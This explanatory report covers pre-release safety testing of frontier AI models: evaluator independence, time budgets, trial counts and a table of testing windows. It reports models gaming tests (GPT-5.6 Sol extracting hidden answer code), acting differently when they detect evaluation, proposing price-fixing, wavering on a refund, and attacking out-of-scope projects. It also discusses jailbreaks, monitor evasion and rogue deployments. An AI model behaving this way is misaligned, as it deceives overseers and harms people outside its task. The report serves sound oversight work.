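# Testing frontier AI models before release: the time available and the independence of evaluators

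## What pre-deployment evaluations are and who carries them out

Pre-deployment evaluations are tests that people inside and outside an AI company carry out before it releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. They look for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. Early in 2026, before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the American company Anthropic shared an early version with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. AISI's researchers spent three working days testing whether the model would try to sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. It never did so in their test scenarios.

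Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and published AISI's findings in its *System Card* (2026), the document in which a company reports its tests of a new model. The card also includes AISI's reasons for caution. AISI had tried a limited number of scenarios, and a model might commit sabotage only very rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. Given one test conversation and one from real use, Opus 4.6 picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for two earlier models. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in real use.

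This testing is necessary because developers train a model on very large amounts of data rather than writing its abilities by hand, and they find out what it can do largely by trying it. Its abilities can also change during training. Anthropic's staff tested several Opus 4.6 checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) and found that some did better on chemical and biological tasks and others on hacking or autonomous work. Their final assessment used the highest score from any checkpoint. The early version that AISI tested was also a checkpoint, but AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

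### What the tests look for

Tests of dangerous abilities measure how much harm a model could do or help someone else do. A simple example is the "capture the flag" challenge. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by UK AISI, describes it as one of the institute's standard tools. Evaluators hide a piece of information, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. This is easy to score because the model either finds the flag or does not, but the results are harder to interpret. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about its ability in others.

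Directly testing whether a model would help someone cause a mass-casualty attack would be dangerous, so evaluators use indirect tests. These include sets of expert questions and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a related but harmless task with and without the model's help. In Anthropic's expert trial, Opus 4.6 was slightly less useful to participants than the model before it, and errors in the laboratory protocols would still have made the protocols fail.

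A broader measure of ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that specialises in AI agents, tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The model kept exploiting flaws in the test, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon at a 50% success rate was about 11 hours when METR scored such attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it scored them as successes. The higher figure is far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably, and METR did not regard either number as a robust measurement.

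Behavioural tests examine what a model tends to do when it has the chance. The company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a year. During Anthropic's pre-release testing, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, then wavered in its reasoning text over whether to skip the payment, since "every dollar counts". It also proposed that its competitors charge the same prices as it did. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise profits, which partly explains this behaviour, though Anthropic was unsure how much. AISI's sabotage scenarios are also behavioural tests.

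Tests of safeguards measure how hard the developer has made it to misuse a model. Anthropic's automated testers found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for help in making controlled drugs, but occasionally complied when the same request used molecular formulas or was framed as an advanced exam question. Developers often give evaluators a second, "helpful-only" version of a model, trained to answer any request, so that they can test its abilities separately from its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes biology and cybersecurity testers who worked with models both with and without their safeguards.

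The relative importance of testing a model's abilities and testing its behaviour depends on how capable models have become. If a model is unable to do something catastrophic, how it tends to behave matters less. For this reason, METR concentrated on ability when assessing GPT-5.6 Sol, though it expected behaviour to become more important as models improve.

### Who does the testing

Company staff do most pre-deployment evaluation. Anthropic ran every evaluation in the Opus 4.6 system card except where it named an outside tester. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, describes the same arrangement across its member firms. Internal teams first assess whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough. The Forum says outside assessors can "complement – but do not replace" this process.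 They may check the company's methods and reasoning, apply their own methods, or provide expertise and extra staff during busy periods.

Those outsiders are third-party evaluators, organisations that are neither part of the company nor owned by it. There are few of them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. Its list of model evaluations begins with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and had reached fifteen reports by September 2026. Twelve involved the developer, and the other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Apollo Research tests mainly for deception and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. SecureBio works on biological risks and is the source of the Virology Capabilities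 Test, one of the sets of expert questions that OpenAI has used before releases.

The remaining evaluators are government bodies. AISI has been building its testing team since November 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department called CAISI until autumn 2026. As CAISI, it helped test Opus 4.6 for biological and cybersecurity risks. By November 2026, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were reporting informally to the White House at the time, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

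States have secret information that private evaluators lack about who might misuse a model and how. Anthropic conceded in the Opus 4.6 system card that it had a limited understanding of such people, partly because it had no access to the relevant information.

Yet even government bodies can usually test a model only if its developer invites them to. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to give AISI its model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had tested the previous version, and Anthropic gave no public reason for the change. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but its text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

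### Who decides on a release

The company itself decides what safeguards a model needs. It follows its safety framework, a policy it has written and published that sets out which test results call for which safeguards. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's specialist teams wrote a report on the model's abilities, and another internal team criticised it. Then the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, and the chief executive determined which level of protection the model needed. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, summed up this last step by saying that the chief executive "decides whatever he wants".

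Anthropic's framework does bind the company to something, but the decision on Opus 4.6 left a good deal to judgment. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could take over the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic had planned to rule this out for models that scored below certain levels on benchmarks, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels, so the benchmarks could not settle the question. The company relied instead on its staff's impressions and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with the supporting software then available or soon to come, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. As a precaution, it also prepared the report on sabotage risks that it had promised for models of this strength.

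Third-party evaluators have generally had no veto over release decisions. Apollo Research looked at early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 and found that the model remarked on being tested so often that getting much evidence either way would require substantial further experiments. Those would have taken a long time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and the model was released without one.

METR has been unusually frank about the limits of its role. After some observers took it for an auditor, it said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. It described that work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaboration. METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform a release. OpenAI had also noted that the GPT-4 testers did not have access to the final version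 of the model. Three years later, METR had much better access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still wrote that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information.

AISI is similarly modest because it considers the methods too immature for an evaluator to certify that a model is safe.

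When people say an evaluator "approved" a model, they usually mean that it published a favourable finding, or merely that it did not object. METR published a favourable finding on GPT-5.6 Sol, concluding that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI that improves itself. Its own measurement had failed, so METR based this conclusion largely on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. Apollo's statement on Opus 4.6 explicitly provided no evidence in either direction, but a reader who saw only that "Apollo tested the model" could easily mistake that for an endorsement.

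### When a finding comes in time

An evaluator without a veto can still make a difference, and there are three routes by which it may do so.

An evaluation finding can delay or stop a release. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and supplied it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic said it did this because of the large jump in the model's abilities. The company acted on its own judgment, not because of an outsider's objection.

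Developers can also respond to a finding by changing the safeguards or the terms of access. AISI's researchers looked for ways around early versions of Anthropic's protections, and Ticong reports that Anthropic altered its defences in response. Anthropic also sets different terms of access for two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available, but only vetted organisations get Mythos 5.1, the version that will carry out sensitive cybersecurity and biology research.

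The deadline here is less strict than the one for stopping a release, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can still tighten the safeguards after launch, although there is some exposure until it does. A developer can't do this once it has released a model that anyone can download. Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI spent several weeks taking outside reviewers through its attempts to retrain the models for harmful purposes, and it changed those experiments after hearing their comments.

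Finally, a finding can inform the public and lawmakers while they still have time to act. This is the aim of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR did not tie the report to any release, so it had no launch date to meet. Timing still mattered because METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and a late warning would describe a situation that had already passed.

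All three routes depend on an evaluator finding the problem and being able to tell someone who can act on it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and the field's independence. One question these doubts raise is whether there is enough time before a release to find what matters. Even Anthropic's own staff worked on Opus 4.6 "under time pressure", and used the model itself to repair the software that was testing it. The other question is whether evaluators are free to report the problems they find, since the company controls their access and often what they may publish, and government evaluators also answer to politicians.

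## The steps of an evaluation and what limits its speed

METR's standard measurement of a model's time horizon uses about 1,000 separate attempts at software tasks. Computers can in theory finish these in about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. People spend the rest of the time on work before, between and after the runs, much of which they have to do in a fixed order.

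### Agreeing terms and setting up

An outside evaluation begins with an agreement. Evaluators who work with OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements and settle with the company what they may see, whether it pays them and what they may publish. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning text, a guide to running it with OpenAI's own agent software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. More computing power does not speed up this stage, but both sides can do much of it before the model is ready.

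Evaluators can also plan their tests in advance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), describes preregistration as best practice. This means that evaluators write and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start connecting the model to their systems.

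To connect an unreleased model, evaluators have to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the interface between it and the test software. Secrecy adds to the work. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and makes a private copy of its agent and analysis code for the people on that evaluation. Only they may generate or see the model's output, so a team that falls behind can't pass transcripts to other colleagues.

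Evaluators start with small runs to catch faults before using much computing power. They also compare early scores with the developer's, because a badly configured server can weaken a model in ways that are hard to see in average results. They then alternate between small and larger runs until they trust the set-up.

### Elicitation and repeated runs

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, is largely trial and error. Evaluators run the model on a few tasks, look at what went wrong, change the instructions or tools and run it again. Much of the effort goes into the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on simulated hacking exercises when the harness preserved the important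 details of a long session.

The computing budget also affects how well a model performs. In a hacking evaluation by AISI that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the largest budget, so the best result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

With more computers, evaluators can try several set-ups at once, but they still can't write the second correction until they have seen how the first one failed.

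Another reason the work has to go in order is that the score will overstate the model's ability if evaluators adjust the harness on the tasks they later report. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five tasks for first exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning, so the reported runs can begin only after elicitation has ended.

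METR runs the model six times on each task in its final set, because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Extra computing power helps most at this step, because the attempts are independent and can run in parallel. But METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

### Reading the transcripts and reporting

A score shows how often the software counted an attempt as a success. To find out why an attempt succeeded or failed, evaluators need the transcript, which contains the instructions, the model's messages and the actions it took. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that its evaluations produce thousands of transcripts, each as long as dozens of pages of text. In one case study, the institute analysed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tools as well as failures that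 were the model's own. A model that refuses a task, or whose tools break, can seem unable to do it.

People cannot read every transcript at this scale. CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, judged it infeasible to check them all for cheating by hand and used AI models to help. NIST, the standards agency that published this work, described such tools as still fairly new and expected evaluators to keep combining them with human reading, for instance by using them to choose which transcripts people read first. METR also combines the two: its software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then check them.

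Human review can change the result considerably. GPT-5.4's successes initially implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. METR's reviewers found that the model had cheated in some of them, and the corrected estimate was about 6 hours.

Evaluators can read results carefully and still fail to interpret them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried discarding the attempts in which the model had cheated, as an alternative to scoring them as failures or successes. This left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Repeating the same tasks might have produced little except more cheating.

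The evaluators then have to write up their findings. UK AISI estimated that its lightest, automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. The company may also review the report. In excerpts from its contracts, OpenAI requires written approval before an evaluator publishes and classes the output of unreleased models as confidential. This review can delay publication without delaying the company's response, because evaluators can tell its staff about a problem as soon as they find it.

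### How many rounds fit into a testing window

A simple formula describes how these steps share the available time:

**total time = set-up + (number of test-and-revise rounds × time per round) + reporting**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that set-up takes 2 working days, each round takes 3 and reporting takes 4. An 8-day window leaves 2 days after set-up and reporting, which is too short for a round. A 20-day window leaves 14 days, enough for four rounds. Making the window two and a half times as long therefore gives the evaluators four chances to find a fault, correct it and test again, instead of none.

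In the same example, faster computers may help only a little. If one day of each round is computing and the other two are human work, doubling the computing speed cuts a round to 2.5 days. The 20-day window then has room for five rounds, but the 8-day window still has room for none. If the evaluators instead prepare enough in advance to cut set-up to 1 day and reporting to 2, the 8-day window has room for one complete round even at the old computing speed.

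In practice, staff can start writing while the last runs finish. An incomplete round still produces some results, but staff will not have had time to fix the faults and repeat the test.

The number of rounds needed also depends on what the early ones find. Before it changed its name in February 2025, UK AISI described three levels of testing that it was working towards, starting with automated tests. If these suggested a relevant increase in ability, AISI would spend one to two weeks on manual elicitation and some expert testing. A large increase, or worrying results at the second level, would lead to several weeks of full expert testing and possibly an uplift trial. Under this plan, evaluators would learn that they need the longest tests only after using part of the time available. AISI left open how often the lighter tests would miss an ability that the heavier ones would catch.

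### How many trials are enough

Some dangerous behaviour may be rare, and evaluators then need many trials to assess it. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate above *p* with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%, which is about 3/*p* trials when *p* is small.

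Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure appears, the evaluator needs roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Reading 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work for one person. For a rate of one in 10,000, both the trials and the reading increase tenfold. That rate can still matter in a popular product, since it would mean about 100 failures in every million conversations.

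AI reviewers reduce how much people have to read, but they make errors. If an AI reviewer catches only 80% of failures, the evaluator needs about 3,750 clean results instead of 3,000. Estimating that percentage also takes human work, which is why the International Network wants evaluators to check AI reviewers against human judgements on a representative sample.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Running one scenario 3,000 times gives good evidence about that scenario but little about others. If a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested, tests it can recognise will not reveal the problem, however many are run.

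METR does not report the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, because measuring such high reliability accurately would require many more tasks, and the result would be much more sensitive to broken ones.

### Why more capable models take longer to test

More capable models can work on longer tasks. METR found in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Even at five times human speed, an agent would need 16 hours for a task that takes an expert 80 hours. More computers allow more attempts at once, but they do much less to shorten a single attempt, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

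Older tests become saturated, meaning that the best models all score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. The newsletter Understanding AI cites MMLU, a set of test questions on which frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Differences this small could be random noise.

Evaluators then have to build harder tests, which may also soon become too easy. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of its tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy opportunities to cheat. Yet METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the larger set as "nearly saturated". In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in June its test of GPT-5.6 Sol was inconclusive.

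Long tasks are slow to build because METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt them, to measure how long each one takes a person. A single measurement of an 80-hour task can take two working weeks of a professional's time. One participant in a discussion published by the research group Epoch AI said that some benchmarks now cost millions of dollars to build and approach saturation within one or two years. Building a test before a model arrives takes no time from the testing window, but if the model is stronger than evaluators expected, they have to build new tests during the window or report a weaker conclusion.

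### The people available

Because so many steps depend on people, the number of trained staff limits how many models an organisation can test at once. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, not counting its leaders, and they also do research, build tests and review companies' risk reports. For METR's study of AI agents inside companies, one researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the agents. METR says it skips some releases because its capacity is limited. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

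*The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) reproduces a statement by Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive. Barnes wrote that METR, other independent organisations and the companies' own safety teams felt "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development. She said they were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the evaluations that companies and governments wanted. The skipped releases and saturated tests support her complaint, although she has a reason to stress METR's needs because it depends on donations.

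METR has been hiring, with what it calls generous support from donors. It has also made its software for running large-scale evaluations freely available, and at least one government unit uses it. New staff and better software should relieve part of the shortage, but new evaluators need training before they can judge whether a model has really solved a difficult task.

### How access changes what a day is worth

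Two evaluators with the same number of days may learn very different amounts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have.

With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings and train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them fully examine and alter its internal states. The information a company provides can also range from a few basic statements to complete internal test reports and details of the training data.

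Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. They tie the time at each level to the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats as adequate for most evaluations.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, see its reasoning, test earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version, and switch safety filters off | The system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
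| AL2 | Also train it on their own data, adjust how it chooses words and see the probabilities behind its choices | Also how the company ran its internal tests and configured the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Large increases in ability |
| AL3 | Also examine and change its internal states, and inspect the safety filters directly | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed account of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

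Evaluators with poor access learn less from each day of testing. If they have only the public version of a model, its safeguards can hide its capabilities, and query limits may keep them from collecting enough data. If they can't see the model's reasoning, they may find it hard to tell a refusal from an inability. If they can see only its answers, they have to estimate how likely a particular answer is by asking repeatedly. They can get a precise estimate with fewer samples if they can see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words. Better access can therefore shorten each round in the time formula.

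A short window also reduces the value of good access. Evaluators with a few days may never read a long internal report. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests, and often find only the obvious problems. The comparison assumes that the number of staff stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. An evaluator that has to split its staff among several models would gain less from the extra days.

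The paper suggests that a company with a tight deadline could partly compensate by giving evaluators richer information or deeper access, but it also says that the different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutes. Both claims can be true, because deeper access speeds up measurements that evaluators already know how to make, while new methods of examining a model's internal states take extra time to use. Some problems, such as a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, are very hard to find from questions and answers alone, however many days the evaluators have.

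Giving evaluators better access creates risks and extra work for companies. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or details of weaknesses in the safeguards. They could work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, or pass know-how from one company to a competitor. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack. Companies also need staff to set up secure access and oversee the work, often when the same people are preparing a release.

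To reduce the security risks, Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators deeper access through a controlled interface, which keeps the model on the company's servers. Companies could add non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, logs of evaluators' activity and supervised reading rooms. To save staff time, they could use standard terms for evaluations and appoint one person to coordinate each one. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could already provide AL2.

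Their case for AL2 is stronger than their case for AL3. Companies had already provided several parts of AL2 separately, such as further training and access to word probabilities. But as of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a model that its developer keeps on its own servers. Much of their confidence in the security measures comes from other industries. They accept that some of the technical tools for protecting secrets are still too inefficient for reliable use at scale.

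Delay is harder to avoid, since a longer evaluation can hold up a release. If the company keeps training the model during the evaluation, the evaluators may spend 20 business days on a version that differs substantially from the one the public gets.

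## How much time evaluators have had, 2023 to 2026

The best publicly documented testing window is the one METR had for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint on July 10 and released the model 28 days (20 weekdays) later, on August 7. METR put its evaluation at three weeks, or about 15 weekdays. It sent OpenAI preliminary results on August 1, which left OpenAI six days to act on them before the release.

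Neither side has made clear how long METR had with the version released to the public. Some published figures for other models count the days from first access to release, and others count days of work. Few indicate how much the tested version differed from the released one.

### The documented windows

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the GPT-5 dates along with figures for twelve other releases. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so a reader who needs certainty about one entry should go to the system card or METR report behind it. In the table below, the rows up to GPT-5.5 rest mainly on this compilation. The rows for the two newest models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash means that these sources give no figure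 or description.

| Model and release date | Who tested it | Access by the calendar | Working time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release; length of access unknown | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Varied by group | A February checkpoint |
| GPT-4o (May 13, 2024) | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release | – | Several snapshots |
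| o1-preview (September 12, 2024) | METR | 9 days | 6 days | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | – | Mostly a single week | – |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days of access | – | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – |
| GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | METR | 28 days | Three weeks | Began with a checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 29, 2025) | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week | An early snapshot |
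| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 15 days up to METR's report | Two weeks | Began with a checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | UK AISI | 11 days | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | Included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026) | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | An early checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | – | – |
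| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 12 days from the first checkpoint | Shorter, but unpublished | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | – | 8 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (preview June 26, general release July 9, 2026) | Four private red-team firms | 23 days to the preview, 36 to general release | – | A test system mirroring the product |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026) | Apollo Research | – | 3 days | A near-final version |

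Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can do much less testing than the length of their access suggests. Some of the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro worked on it full time, while others spent one to three days a week on it. Apollo had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days but could run the model at high volume and read its reasoning on only two of them.

Testing time is least well documented for the newest models. METR lists what OpenAI gave it for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, but not how many days it had. OpenAI's summaries of the work by AISI, Apollo and SecureBio on that model give no durations either. AISI described its time with GPT-6 Astra only as "limited". METR's list of evaluations includes Claude Opus 5.5, with a report dated September 22, 2026, but does not include how long any evaluation took. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of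 product, confirmed to Axios that the company also used outside testers for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, but her published remarks give no duration (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

### Whether the windows have shrunk

Much of the table's apparent drop from months to days comes from comparing different kinds of work. The rows for GPT-4 and GPT-4o describe whole programmes in which many people tried out successive versions, whereas most later rows describe one organisation's evaluation. A large programme can also run alongside a short evaluation. For GPT-5, Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints with more than 70 experts, though Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it is hardly independent.

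It is fairer to follow one evaluator at a time, and the trends differ between evaluators. METR's working time on OpenAI models rose from six days for o1-preview to about three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time on Anthropic models fell from eight days (six of them weekdays) for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, and it did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. CAISI had one week for both Opus models. The private firms that tried to break GPT-5.6's safeguards had more than a month, far longer than Apollo had to look for deception in GPT-6 Astra two months later.

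Each of these series has only a few data points, and a shorter window may mean that the evaluator had less to do. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, which it had examined three months earlier, so it could reuse much of its earlier reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI says its private red-team firms know its policies and safeguards from previous launches and do not start from scratch each time.

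That defence is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called a significant step up in hacking ability. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had limited time for testing and the model often remarked that it was being tested.

Some tests of such a model no longer fit comfortably into a few days. In one of OpenAI's own trials, GPT-6 Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke into a web browser. Experts then found that the test browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. The two runs took 41 hours, more than half of a three-day window, not counting the time the experts spent checking the result.

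The undisclosed testing windows could be longer or shorter than the published ones. A company has some reason to publish a long window and leave out a short one. However, evaluators often mention a short window as a caveat on their findings, as METR did when it wrote that its work on o3 took "only three weeks", so short windows may be overrepresented in the published record.

There is also very little early evidence from which to measure a decline. After its March 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude, METR published no model evaluations until August 2024. Claims that evaluators used to have much more time therefore depend heavily on the example of GPT-4.

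### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, while testers now had only days. Its sources included people involved in the testing, who said the work had become less thorough and lacked sufficient resources. They said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarise the report.

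An unnamed current tester called the change "reckless" and said this was a time for more caution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and that the companies were all in a rush. His remarks concern the industry's incentives, so the tester's account is the more direct evidence about the shortened schedule.

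The sources also complained about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had committed to using custom data, further training of the model and outside experts to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini said that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after such training, but gave no equivalent result for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the version it released.

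OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for further training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. In the two outlets' reports, OpenAI defended the faster schedule but did not dispute that testing had become shorter.

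The table supports only part of the Financial Times's comparison. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before release, according to its system card, which doesn't give the length of anyone's access. For o3, METR had at least 15 days, but other testers could have had less than a week, since companies give different people access at different times. The newspaper's report is therefore good evidence that some o3 testers had days and thought this inadequate, but weaker evidence that the whole testing programme shrank from six months to days.

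Heidecke's point about automation is plausible for tests that staff have already built and can rerun on each new model. It does not apply to the complaint about further training, because that work requires people to prepare new data and experts to judge the results.

### More days or the final version

Developers finish a model shortly before they release it, so an evaluator who wants more time usually has to start with an earlier version. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. Apollo had less than half that time with GPT-6 Astra, but it tested a version that OpenAI described as near-final and representative.

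Which of these is better depends on the test. A model's ability to answer virology questions may change little in the last weeks of development, but its safeguards can change a lot, partly because developers fix the weaknesses that evaluators report. The evaluators then need access again to check whether the fixes work.

AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a method of getting round the model's safeguards that works for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not properly test that version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the repair.

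For GPT-5.6, OpenAI and AISI instead worked in several rounds, in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round before launch, often within hours. By the release, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported method, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. For this kind of test, the number of rounds on the latest safeguards is more informative than the total days.

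### Tests and documents that came late

Some outside testing continues after a model is public. OpenAI's red-teamers worked on GPT-4o until late June 2024, about six weeks after its launch on May 13, so the system card that records their work must have appeared even later. METR's report on GPT-4o followed on August 7, twelve weeks after launch. METR also published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than a month after Anthropic released the model, but its reports on o1-preview and GPT-5 came out on the day of release.

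When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI had not finished testing whether the model could evade monitoring while working as an agent, so it was less sure how the model might get past monitors in practice. AISI was also still running experiments to interpret one of its main findings, that in simulated hacking exercises the model had attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task. AISI did not yet know how much this behavior depended on the model's suspicion that the setting was simulated.

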